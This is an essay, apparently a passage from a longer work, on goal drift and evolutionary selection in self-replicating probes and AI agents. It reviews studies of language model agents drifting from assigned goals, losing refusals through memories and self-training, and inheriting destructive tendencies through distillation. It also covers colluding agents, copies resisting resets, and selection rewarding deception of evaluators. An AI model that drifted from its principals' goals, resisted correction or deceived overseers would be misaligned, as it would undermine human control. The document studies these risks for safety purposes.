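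A redesign can also change the mechanism that tests changes. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a revised improvement mechanism may have different preferences or accept changes that the old one would have rejected. Makers would therefore have to recheck their guarantees after each revision. It remains an open question whether goals would survive a long series of revisions.

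### Going back to the original

Because digital minds are data, an institution can always return to an earlier version. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests often resetting AI systems to a well-tested state. An office assistant reset every morning can't spend months developing a habit of deleting files without asking, and its testers need to check only what can happen in a day. But it also forgets everything useful it learned about the office. For work that takes years, such as research, the report proposes that copies that have spent much less time on the problem approve each new idea. These supervisors could slow the work and might reject good ideas they don't understand. Frequent resets could also be seriously wrong morally if the systems have interests of their own.

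For hard cases, an institution could wake an archived copy of the original mind and ask it to judge. The copy would have had no chance to drift while it was archived. However, someone has to explain the case to it, and if the world has changed a great deal, the explanation may be long enough to change the copy's values too. A different choice of facts could also produce a different verdict, and the copy could face its own ontological crisis when it learns the new science.

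One precaution is to activate several copies, give them the arguments in different orders and let them discuss their conclusions. This reduces the influence of any one order but takes more time and computing power. Ten arguments can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, so a panel can try only a small fraction of them.

If the copies still disagree, a cautious institution could choose an option that is clearly not disastrous, even if it isn't the best. It could then design weak AI systems to recognize the troublesome argument and keep other systems away from it. A more extreme institution could halt philosophy or even all technological progress, which would also remove the need for better successors. But it would then be stuck with its mistakes. An incoherent set of values could last because nobody was allowed to examine it, and a civilization that stopped too early might be unable to leave Earth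 before the Sun makes it uninhabitable.

None of these measures helps much when a copy's goals refer to itself. If each copy wants its own survival, waking another adds one more rival, and a copy that wants to keep its memories has a reason to resist being reset. Designers need to remove such goals before making any copies.

*AGI and Lock-in* considers it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. That seems plausible for a rich institution with many copies in one place, but more doubtful for a lone probe, which would have to do the work, supervise it and judge it, with any outside help light-years away.

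### Drift or a change of mind

Not every change in what a system pursues is a fault. Suppose the Eudaimonians had only biological people in mind, and their probes later conclude that minds running on computers can have good lives too. The probes might have drifted, or they might have understood their makers' goal better than the makers did. *AGI and Lock-in* gives three grounds for suspecting drift:

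- The new judgement plainly contradicts values that the original stated clearly.
- The original hears a short but faithful summary and is confident that the new version has broken a rule it never wanted broken.
- The judgement depends on the order of the arguments, or on something else that the judges themselves consider irrelevant.

If archived founders hear the arguments for computer minds in several different orders and agree every time, their agreement looks like a justified change of mind. It looks more like drift if they agree only when one particular argument comes first. Each generation should be compared with the original, not just with the previous generation, because many small changes could each seem acceptable and still add up to a large one.

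The summaries are a weak point because almost any good decision can sound terrible if its summary leaves out a crucial fact. The report therefore suggests either a strict definition of "faithful" or a very high bar for declaring drift, though a high bar will also miss some real drift.

Some makers would want their probes' values to improve through reflection, which a rule against all change would prevent. *AGI and Lock-in* allows that careful reflection might lead minds with very different starting points to similar conclusions. Probes free to reflect might then all abandon their makers' original goals and still agree with one another.

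## Goal drift measured in AI systems

Researchers can test premise 5, that identical copies keep identical goals, on AI agents, though not yet on probes. Copies of a language model start with identical weights. Apart from some randomness in word choice, any difference in what they pursue must come from their context (the instructions, messages and past actions that a model works from during a task), memory kept between tasks, or further training that alters the weights.

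### Keeping a goal through a long task

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agent is instructed to pursue one goal, either maximizing profit or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Every quarter it receives a budget and a list of stocks, and the stocks that suit one goal don't suit the other. It also receives emails and news articles that encourage the other goal, but none contains a direct instruction to switch. The drift score compares the agent's purchases with those of the same model without this pressure. If the model puts 80 percent of its budget into stocks that fit its goal without pressure and 60 percent with it, the score is 0.2.

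The study tested four models from 2024, and all of them drifted when the instructions only stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. The drift nearly disappeared when a few added sentences told the agent to pursue only that goal and ignore the other.

A harder version resembles the Eudaimonians' plan to expand first and create good lives later. The agent had to maximize profit until the fund reached $5 billion, then notice this for itself and switch to its real goal of low emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the hardest conditions, however, it kept some high-emission stocks that it should have sold. The other models also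 tended to drift more by failing to sell than by buying.

The length of the record doesn't seem to be the main cause of drift. When the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with one meaningless message of equal length, most drift scores were much lower. When they instead replaced the agent's past responses with random strings, agents drifted more as the number of these responses grew. This suggests that agents imitate the behaviour in their own record, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. A Eudaimonian probe with the same tendency would finish the race with billions of years of Locust behaviour to imitate.

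Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no failures in 240 runs, which is encouraging, but its failure rate could still be about 1 percent. At 1 percent per generation, 31 percent of lines of copies would have drifted by the 37th generation.

### Inheriting another agent's history

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With profit as the goal and 30 quarters of pressure towards green investments, all the newer models kept to the goal, while GPT-4o mini drifted again. The researchers then gave each newer model the full history of one run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had the model continue the run for ten quarters. The instructions still named profit as the only goal.

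Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and mostly increased it. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered reliably. In a longer test, GPT-4o mini spent 32 quarters on a temporary emissions goal and then ten more in which it should have switched to profit. Of the models that took over from it, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited.

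This resembles inheritance between copies. An agent that duplicates itself in the middle of a task gives the duplicate its history along with its weights and instructions, much as Laing's machine passes on changes acquired during its life. The duplicate inherits the drift even though the stated goal is intact and its hash would match. The comparison is imperfect because the history came from GPT-4o mini, a different and weaker model, whereas a true copy would receive a history that its own weights had produced.

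Menon and colleagues also tested whether models would adopt a new goal after pursuing a different one. Each model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and the researchers then rewrote its instructions to name low emissions as the goal, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did so in most runs, and in one it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximizing profit. An operator who restores the correct goal file in a drifted copy may therefore also have to erase the copy's record of its past actions.

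Resistance to drift was hard to predict from other abilities. Qwen3-235B followed its original instructions more often than most models when a user's message openly contradicted them, but it was among the quickest to adopt another agent's drift. Resistance also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, nearly all the newer models recovered from GPT-4o mini's drift under pressure.

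Drift within a conversation may also have a limit. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off, and that simple reminders of the goal lowered the level at which it settled. Errors in Orgel's equation level off in the same way when *α* is below 1.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their goals were a few sentences of instructions. The experiments didn't test systems designed for stability, which might have goals trained into their weights or stored in a protected component. But GPT-5.1 resisted drift under pressure in nearly every condition, so such drift isn't inevitable in a language model.

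### Memories that wear down a constraint

Many agents keep notes to improve on later tasks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025), a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its past attempts. Its weights never changed. The agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4 percent before this process to 54.4 percent with its notes in context, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

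The office assistant's notes took months to change its behaviour, but a single event can change an agent suddenly. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent behaved safely until round 60 and then became much less safe. According to its logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned that refunds bring high ratings. A copy that never met that customer would not have had this experience to learn from.

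Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate to 66.9 percent, well short of the original level. Resetting the memory should work better. In a related test with 40 invented case histories, leading models often chose actions that had earned good feedback before but harmed the user or the business. They never did so without the histories. This result supports the frequent resets that *AGI and Lock-in* suggests.

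In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied a trained habit instead of a refusal. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use a coding tool when solving mathematics problems, then gave it easy problems that it could solve more efficiently without the tool. The results stayed in its context. The table shows how it then performed on hard problems, which often required the tool. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO rewards it for good ones.

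| Model | Tool use before | Tool use after five rounds | Accuracy before | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

The two versions with extra training started out better than the version without it but ended up slightly worse. The model arguably lost a skill rather than changed its goal, since it was still trying to solve the problems. But a probe's habit of checking for life before mining could fade in the same way.

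Han and colleagues also had eight agents play a game in which collusion succeeded only if enough of them took part. Training had made the agents reluctant to collude. When two or four colluders were enough, early successes encouraged the rest, and collusion rose over three rounds. When the game required six or eight, early failures discouraged them. Copies that can see one another's successes may therefore drift together, in which case a vote among them would not correct the drift.

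### Agents that rewrite themselves

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested whether undoing a change to an agent's self-description also undoes the change in its behaviour. The original description called for careful reasoning, and the edited one for quick, decisive answers. The agent then built up memories from users who rewarded speed, and Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories. Another model scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive style. The original agent scored 2.0, the edited one with memories 7.0 and the restored one 5.4, so the share of the shift that survived was

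(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The experiment used only five test tasks and one family of models. It also had no control agent that kept the original description throughout and met the same users. Without that comparison, the agent may just have learned from its memories that users like speed, whatever its description was at the time.

Some designers try to prevent an agent from changing its most important instructions. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that may rewrite its own code, prompts and identity profile, but can't delete or demote five core principles. Several models review its changes to itself, and its operator can always stop every process at once. These rules protect the text of the principles, but adding notes to memory was enough to cut the refusal rate of Shao and colleagues' coding agent by nearly half. A review would therefore have to cover memory too, and judge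 how harmless-looking notes will affect later decisions.

Changes to how an agent works can be just as hard to judge. Shao and colleagues used a program to improve an agent's procedure for writing code. The best version generated three answers and combined them. This seemingly harmless change cut the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The combining step tended to select the most detailed answer, and a detailed answer to a harmful request does more damage than a vague one. The program had optimized only coding performance, so this was another update that passed its test despite reducing refusals, which the test didn't measure.

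### Training on their own output

Further training changes a model's weights. Shao and colleagues examined models that improve by setting themselves coding tasks and solving them. All of them became less safe on standard tests, even though the coding tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. The decline was gradual, unlike the customer-service agent's. An agent that had trained itself to operate a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original rate.

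Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that such losses are unavoidable in any group of AI systems that keeps training itself without outside correction. Let *V* be the human standard of safety and *Θ*<sub>*t*</sub> the state of the group after *t* rounds. Since each state depends only on the one before, the information it holds about the standard can't increase:

*I*(*V*; *Θ*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) ≤ *I*(*V*; *Θ*<sub>*t*</sub>)

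This is a standard result of information theory, but it allows the two sides to be equal. A group that copied its weights exactly would satisfy it forever without losing anything. For an actual decline, Wang and colleagues need a further assumption, that behaviours fade when they don't appear in the new training data. If a behaviour has probability *p*, the chance that it is missing from *N* examples is

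(1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

A precaution that appears once in 10,000 outputs on average has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a training set of 10,000 outputs. If the model rarely takes the precaution, it may do so even less often in the next round.

The examples from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, are striking but weaker evidence. One agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and others joined and wrote doctrine for it. In another thread, agents added details to a plan for destroying human civilization. These are selected conversations, and they show agents following their context, not changes in their weights over generations.

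The mathematics also suggests a remedy, which is to mix stored examples of the original behaviour into every round of training. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) compared several methods for training a model on new tasks without losing its safety. The best was DER, which replays stored examples alongside the new ones. It worked on three models and three kinds of task, even when much of the new data was harmful. A replicator could carry such examples in its blueprint, protected by the same codes as everything else. However, they would preserve only the behaviour its makers had thought to store, and nobody has tested the method over thousands of rounds.

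### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Companies often make cheaper models by distillation, which means training a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 open models, concludes that distillation and other late training may systematically weaken safety. A student can also pick up traits that appear nowhere in its training data, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then filtered the lists and used them to train a student that started from the same original model as the teacher. This made the student more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal as its own.

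van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, got the same result and extended it to people. A Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named Trump in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for a student of an ordinary teacher. A classifier trained to spot a panda-loving teacher's numbers did barely better than chance. But the effect was uneven. Students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name them, and a third model, Ministral, showed almost no effect at all. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also found strong transfer among similar traits, so a student may end up with a neighbour of its teacher's preference.

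In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) passed a tendency to delete things from a teacher model to student models. They trained the teacher to choose destructive actions, then had it carry out safe tasks, such as listing directories. They discarded every record that mentioned deletion or used any of a long list of related words, and trained the students on the rest. On ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the students chose a destructive action first 35.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent for the original model. When agents could investigate and act over several turns, 33.9 percent of the students' runs ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 6.4 percent for the original model.

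The size of the effect varied widely. Three students that differed only in the random seed used in training chose destruction first between 8.8 and 59.8 percent of the time. The filter removed between 39 and 84 percent of the biased teachers' records but almost none of the control teachers', so the pattern of what remained may also have carried information, even if each record looked unbiased.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) doubt that subliminal learning is a reliable channel. LoRA is a training method that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small set of adjustments to add to them. The rank of these adjustments determines how complex they can be. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt.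 In one test, a student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when given the same standard instructions as in training, but in only 12.9 percent without them, close to the 8.9 percent measured before training. Van der Weijden and colleagues and Dang and colleagues both used LoRA, so their results may not carry over to full training.

The transfer of traits from teacher to student also seems to depend on the two models sharing an origin. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found much weaker transfer between different models, and the survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports none when teacher and student come from different starting models. Successive generations of a replicator would normally share an origin, which favours transfer. According to the survey, whether traits persist through repeated distillation is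 an open question.

Copying the weights exactly avoids this problem, which arises only if each generation trains the next on its own outputs, as a lineage that improves its successors might. In that case, reading or filtering the training data would not show which goals the successor had received, so the makers would have to test its behaviour directly.

### Family trees of published models

People have already produced large families of modified AI models. Developers publish models on the website Hugging Face, and others often fine-tune them (train them further for a particular purpose) and publish the results. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced the family trees of 1.86 million of these models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. One tree starts from an IBM model with 18 direct descendants, only two of which have descendants of their own. The tree contains 147 models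 but spans only five generations.

The researchers treated each model's published description as its DNA. Three traits changed in a consistent direction down the generations:

- Licences became more permissive, or required later versions to stay open too. Some descendants departed from the terms of the model they came from.
- Models that listed many languages gave way to models that listed only English.
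- Documentation became shorter and relied more on templates and automatic text.

Models in the same family resembled one another more than unrelated models did, but siblings were more alike than parent and child. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern, because a child that changes independently differs from its parent by one set of changes and from its sibling by two. Siblings can be more alike only if they tend to change in the same way. For example, if two developers each take a multilingual model with a restrictive licence and publish an English-only version under a permissive licence, the two versions match each other on both traits and differ from the parent on both.

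Developers therefore made the changes themselves and decided which models to build on and how to describe them, rather than only selecting among random variants. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the market for English-language products and a preference for open software pushed many developers in the same direction, but they can't separate these pressures with their data.

The study is poor evidence about goals, because a model's published description and its behaviour can change independently. A fine-tuned model may still speak French even if its description lists only English. These families were also not meant to be stable, since people fine-tune a model to change it. The closest parallel for a replicator is a fleet whose members all adapt to similar conditions. If the same instruction hinders every probe, and each probe is allowed to edit it, separate lineages could all drop it without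 any copying error.

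## When a mutant lineage takes over

Premise 6 is correct that natural selection cannot act on a population of exact copies, but the earlier premises imply only that nearly all copies will be exact. With a mutation rate of one in a billion, a fleet of 100 billion probes would include around 100 mutants, and their descendants could in principle replace all the other probes. Whether this happens depends on how much faster the mutants multiply and how long the competition lasts.

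### Price's equation

The technologist Perry Metzger predicted that natural selection would never end, because it acts wherever competitors for limited resources pass on their characteristics. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky objected that Metzger hadn't asked how much selection there would be. The geneticist George Price's equation, known as Price's equation, gives the amount of selection.

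Let *z* be any trait that can be measured, and let *f* be the number of copies a replicator makes. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the full equation for the change in the average of *z* from one generation to the next:

Δ*z*<sub>avg</sub> = Cov(*f*/*f*<sub>avg</sub>, *z*) + E(*z*′ − *z*)

The first term is a covariance, which is positive if replicators with more of the trait tend to make more copies. The second term measures how much offspring differ from their parents on average, giving more weight to parents with more offspring. In this term, *z*′ is the average trait value among a replicator's offspring.

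Suppose *z* is 1 for a mutant and 0 for a faithful copy, so that its average is *p*, the share of mutants. If mutants multiply faster by a fraction *s*, the first term is

*sp*(1 − *p*) / (1 + *sp*)

If *s* is 0.01 and half the copies are mutants, the mutants' share grows by a quarter of a percentage point per generation. If only one copy in a billion is a mutant, their share grows by one part in 100 billion. If there are no mutants, the term is zero, which is premise 6 expressed mathematically.

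The second term allows traits to change without competition. If every office assistant learns to ask slightly fewer questions and passes its notes to its successor, the average number of questions falls even though no assistant makes more copies than another, and Premise 6 does not prevent this.

### Yudkowsky's conditions

Yudkowsky lists what evolution needs in order to build complex adaptations:

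- There are entities that replicate.
- Their characteristics vary substantially.
- Their rates of reproduction vary substantially.
- The characteristics stay correlated with reproduction.
- Offspring inherit the characteristics with high fidelity over many generations.
- Newborns often make up a significant fraction of the breeding population.
- All of this remains true through many iterations.

Companies compete, die and sometimes spin off new companies, but they don't pass on their traits reliably. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, the effects of selection can't accumulate for more than about four generations.

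Self-replicating machines with encrypted blueprints pass on their traits almost perfectly but lack the variation that natural selection needs. Any change to the blueprint is fatal, so inherited differences can come only from construction errors. Yudkowsky imagines an error that saves a nanodevice a single carbon atom, so that it copies itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000, an advantage of one part in 100 million. The devices would also run out of atoms after a small number of generations, and machines that don't die leave no room for new ones. If they consumed the whole Earth, less than one further generation might pass before the Sun died.

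High fidelity also has a disadvantage, because a mutant probe would pass on its changed goal as reliably as the faithful probes pass on theirs. A company with an unusual culture, by contrast, loses that culture as managers come and go.

### Losing a restraint

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised what seems to be the strongest objection, in a comment under *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. He argued that Yudkowsky's conditions may be necessary for complex new structures, but that a dangerous change can be very simple. He imagined nanobots that replicate until a separate circuit stops them. If a mutation leaves one nanobot's offspring without a working circuit, they multiply without limit, which requires only what Bostrom called "a one-step selection."

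A complex adaptation takes far longer because each step usually has to spread before the next can build on it. By Yudkowsky's figures, a gene with a 3 percent advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. If a new weapon needed three specific changes, each useless without the others and each with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per copy, all three would occur together in one copy in 10<sup>27</sup>. A restraint that one such change could disable would fail a billion billion times as often.

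The Eudaimonians depend on a restraint of this kind, since their probes have to stop expanding when the race is over. Designers could make it harder to lose by installing several independent stop circuits, any one of which could halt a probe. They could also reverse the default, so that a probe halts unless it has a working circuit telling it to continue. With either change, a mutant would need more than one chance error to keep expanding.

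### Variation from learning and design

Bostrom (2004) argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* that preventing copying errors wouldn't be enough. He accepts that error-correcting codes and cryptography could make these errors negligible. But emulated minds might still exchange mental modules, add new abilities or mature, and any of these changes could produce a mind that cares only about multiplying. Preventing this might require a static society that bans experiments and enhancement.

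Remmelt (2025) argues in *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* that evolution acts through every interaction between an AI system's parts and their surroundings, whereas a control program acts only through the system's digital processing. In the longer essay behind this list of mistakes, Remmelt describes several sources of variation: an AI system that learns constantly writes new code, machines pass code to one another, and replacement parts differ slightly. Whatever helps the hardware last or multiply will tend to become more common, even if no program detects the difference. Remmelt argues that to deny such a system would evolve, one would have to assume that none of its countless variants ever has any advantage.

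This is a good argument that exact copying doesn't rule out evolution, but the essay doesn't calculate the rate of selection, so it doesn't establish how fast evolution would go. Yudkowsky's nanodevice also has an advantage above zero, but one that would hardly matter.

Evolution could be much faster if AI systems design their successors. HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, points out that AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for random mutations. Its comments accompany a paper from April 2026 by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, *Evolvable AI*, which distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that such AI is domesticated rather than feral and not yet a Darwinian threat, a dispute noted by the blog prior probability,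 in *Is evolvable AI a threat?*

Harris models self-designing AI as a tree on which each program designs programs that have never existed, while humans decide how much computing power each one gets. Fitness, meaning reproductive success, does not always rise in this model and can even fall to zero. If fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, whose descendants stay identical to it, fitness is certain to approach the highest level within reach. Exact copying helps selection here because it stops a successful design from being lost in the next redesign. If deceiving human evaluators also wins computing power, selection favours both real ability and deception.

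Copying the weights exactly may not prevent any of this. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), AI agents evolved because the experimenters copied successful agents' standing instructions with small changes. The agents adapted to what the market rewarded, but also developed undesirable traits that it didn't directly reward.

### How fast mutants catch up

A simple model can put numbers on a takeover. Let *F* be the number of faithful copies and *M* the number of mutants. Measure time *n* in e-foldings, where one e-folding is the time in which an error-free population grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.718. This is about 1.44 doublings. Faithful copies lose a fraction *u* of their growth to mutation, and mutants multiply faster by a fraction *s*:

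d*F*/d*n* = (1 − *u*)*F*

d*M*/d*n* = (1 + *s*)*M* + *uF*

The ratio of mutants to faithful copies, *r* = *M*/*F*, then obeys

d*r*/d*n* = (*s* + *u*)*r* + *u*

If there are no mutants at the start, the solution is

*r* = (*u* / (*s* + *u*)) × (*e*<sup>(*s* + *u*)*n*</sup> − 1)

When the mutation rate *u* is much smaller than the mutants' advantage *s*, the mutants become as numerous as the original lineage after roughly ln(*s*/*u*)/*s* e-foldings. With an advantage of 1 percent and a mutation rate of one in a billion, this takes about 1,600 e-foldings. Reducing the mutation rate by a factor of 100 billion, to 10<sup>−20</sup>, increases the time only to about 4,100. Higher fidelity barely slows a takeover because *u* affects the time only through its logarithm. A larger advantage therefore shortens the time far more than a higher mutation rate does.

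Fidelity helps much more by preventing a first mutant. The formula treats a billionth of a mutant as if it could multiply, but a real population has to wait for a whole one. In *N* copyings, the chance that no mutant appears is about

*e*<sup>−*uN*</sup>

At a mutation rate of 10<sup>−20</sup>, the chance of at least one mutant among 100 billion copies is one in a billion. Makers therefore need *uN* to be far below 1, where *N* includes every replacement for a worn-out machine. If 100 billion probes each replaced themselves every 10,000 years for a billion years, they would make 10<sup>16</sup> copies, and the chance of a mutant would rise to one in 10,000.

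A mutant may still die out by chance. In a population of constant size, the chance that it spreads is roughly twice its advantage, so a mutant with a 1 percent advantage would fail about 49 times out of 50. It has a better chance in a growing population, because most lines survive.

Preventing copying errors does not stop one lineage from taking over if the founders already differ in how fast they multiply. Bostrom expects that some people would copy themselves as often as possible if they could, and would give up leisure to do so. If one founder in a million did this and multiplied 1 percent faster than the others, that founder's descendants would equal the rest of the population in number after about 1,400 e-foldings, even with perfect copying.

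### Growth runs out

There are roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. A single replicator that somehow multiplied to that number would pass through only

ln(10<sup>80</sup>) ≈ 184 e-foldings

For mutants with a 1 percent advantage, 184 e-foldings is far too few. At a mutation rate of one in a billion, they would end up as about one copy in two million. By the formula, mutants that multiply twice as fast (*s* = 1) would match the originals in number after 21 e-foldings, or after 46 if the mutation rate is 10<sup>−20</sup>. Allowing for the wait until the first whole mutant appears raises these figures to about 41 and 92, still well short of 184.

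A mutant lineage has much less time to take over if the probes fill only one galaxy, because reaching 100 billion probes takes only 25 e-foldings. With a mutation rate of one in a billion, the first mutant would probably appear when there were about a billion probes. The faithful probes would then multiply another hundredfold before the galaxy was full. A mutant that multiplied twice as fast would have about 10,000 descendants by then, or one probe in 10 million.

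Selection can continue after growth stops if copies die and others replace them. If mutants and originals die at the same rate, that rate cancels out of their ratio, so the formula still holds, with *n* now counting rounds of replacement. If probes last 10,000 years, 1,600 rounds take 16 million years. If a company replaces its AI agents once a day, 1,600 rounds take less than four and a half years. If one agent in 100 also acquires the relevant change each day through an edit to its instructions, mutants with a 1 percent advantage become as numerous as the originals in 55 days, with mutation contributing about as much to their rise as selection. Probes that rarely need replacing would evolve much more slowly, as Yudkowsky expected of his nanodevices.

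### Hanson's frontier

A moving frontier can also sustain selection. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson describes a wave of colonists spreading between stars or other "oases" of useful resources. A seed lands at an unoccupied oasis, builds industry and launches more seeds. Hanson assumes that technology has stopped improving, each oasis has limited resources, and seeds fail more often on longer trips.

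The probes at each stop launch the next hop, so selection at the front can act over all 20,000 generations of a crossing in short hops, rather than just the 37 doublings that produce 100 billion probes. Probes that arrive late find the best oases taken. A lineage that advances 1 percent more slowly than its neighbour falls a full hop behind after 500 light-years, and the neighbour can then claim the stars ahead of both.

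According to Hanson, the colonists at the front therefore all end up with similar strategies, close to the fastest possible. They spend little on luxuries, use up an oasis without regard for what happens there later, and accept such high risks that, as with many plants, only one seed per oasis survives on average. Those who fall behind take even bigger risks to catch up, or disappear from the front.

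Hanson's analysis requires enough stability of personality between generations, generations and variation. Accurately copied probes would easily meet the first two requirements, but they might not vary enough if they all came from one careful maker. Hanson's frontier is more likely if several civilizations or rival factions launch probes with different goals. Hanson gives at least a 5 percent chance that the assumptions will apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants in a million years.

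The model gives a better outlook for the regions behind the frontier. A colony can leave a few members behind to develop its oasis with very little effect on its performance in the race, and defending even a moderately developed oasis takes fewer resources than invading it. The settlers' goals would then shape the region for a long time. Hanson expects those goals to be somewhat arbitrary, because the race selects only weakly against staying put. Selection at the frontier would therefore hardly work against the Eudaimonians' plans for good lives, but it wouldn't preserve them, so the plans would survive only if the probes copied them accurately at every hop.

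### How large an advantage could be

Shulman estimated that carrying the goal would slow a Eudaimonian probe by about a trillionth. After 10 billion light-years, the probe would be a hundredth of a light-year behind a Locust, far less than one hop, so a mutant that only deleted the goal would gain almost nothing.

A mutant that stopped acting on a costly value could gain much more. If faithful copies spend a share *c* of their resources on something other than making copies, and growth is proportional to what remains, a mutant that spends nothing on it has an advantage of

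*s* = *c* / (1 − *c*)

Safeguards also slow replication. Checking the hash of a trillion-bit blueprint takes about two minutes, a tiny fraction of the 500 years Kowald allows for building a probe. Scrapping one offspring in a thousand slows replication far more. A mutant that kept them all would gain up to 0.1 percent, though some would be too damaged to work. The table shows how long the formula predicts various kinds of mutants would take to catch up with the original lineage.

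| What the mutant gives up | Advantage *s* | E-foldings if *u* = 10<sup>−9</sup> | E-foldings if *u* = 10<sup>−20</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying the goal | 10<sup>−12</sup> | 690 million | 18 trillion |
| Checking the hash | 8 × 10<sup>−9</sup> | 260 million | 3.4 billion |
| Scrapping one offspring in 1,000 | 0.001 | 14,000 | 39,000 |
| Inspections that take 1 percent of resources | 0.01 | 1,600 | 4,100 |
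| Good lives that take 10 percent of resources | 0.11 | 170 | 390 |
| Good lives that take half of resources | 1 | 21 | 46 |

The makers can therefore influence *s* as well as *u*. Postponing good lives until the race is over also leaves the Eudaimonians' own mutants with almost nothing to gain before then.

The danger returns when the faithful probes stop expanding, because a mutant that continues can then outgrow them. One mutant needs only 25 e-foldings to produce 100 billion descendants, if it can find the resources. If faithful probes already hold every star system and can defend them with as few resources as Hanson assumes, the mutant cannot expand. If attackers have the advantage, it could use other probes as raw material, as in the predator models of the Fermi paradox debate, and its growth would depend on how many probes it could reach.

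Bostrom distinguishes two ways the faithful lineage could lose such a contest. It might lose its resources and die out, or it might keep everything it has while its share of the total shrinks towards zero. He considers the second also a disaster, because the winners would take resources that could have supported good lives.

### Eigen's error threshold

Selection can also work in favour of the original goals. If mutants multiply more slowly than faithful copies by a fraction *d*, then *s* is −*d*. As long as *u* is smaller than *d*, the ratio of mutants to faithful copies doesn't grow forever but settles at

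*u* / (*d* − *u*)

Suppose Locust probes that lose some of their drive to expand multiply half as fast as faithful ones. With a mutation rate of one in a billion, they would level off at two for every billion faithful probes. But if the mutation rate *u* is greater than the mutants' reproductive disadvantage *d*, mutants appear faster than competition removes them, and the faithful share shrinks towards zero.

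This limit is a version of the error threshold that Manfred Eigen derived in 1971 for self-copying molecules. Suppose that a blueprint has *L* digits, that each has a chance *μ* of changing in one copying, and that the original multiplies *σ* times as fast as its mutants. A copy is perfect with a chance of about *e*<sup>−*μL*</sup>, so the original survives only if *σe*<sup>−*μL*</sup> is above 1, or

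*μL* < ln *σ*

*μ* has to be below 7 × 10<sup>−13</sup> for a blueprint of a trillion bits that multiplies twice as fast as its mutants. Space systems routinely achieve one wrong bit in a billion, which would be far too many if every bit mattered. Voting among 21 stored copies would keep *μ* below the threshold even if the blueprint multiplied faster than its mutants by only one part in a million billion.

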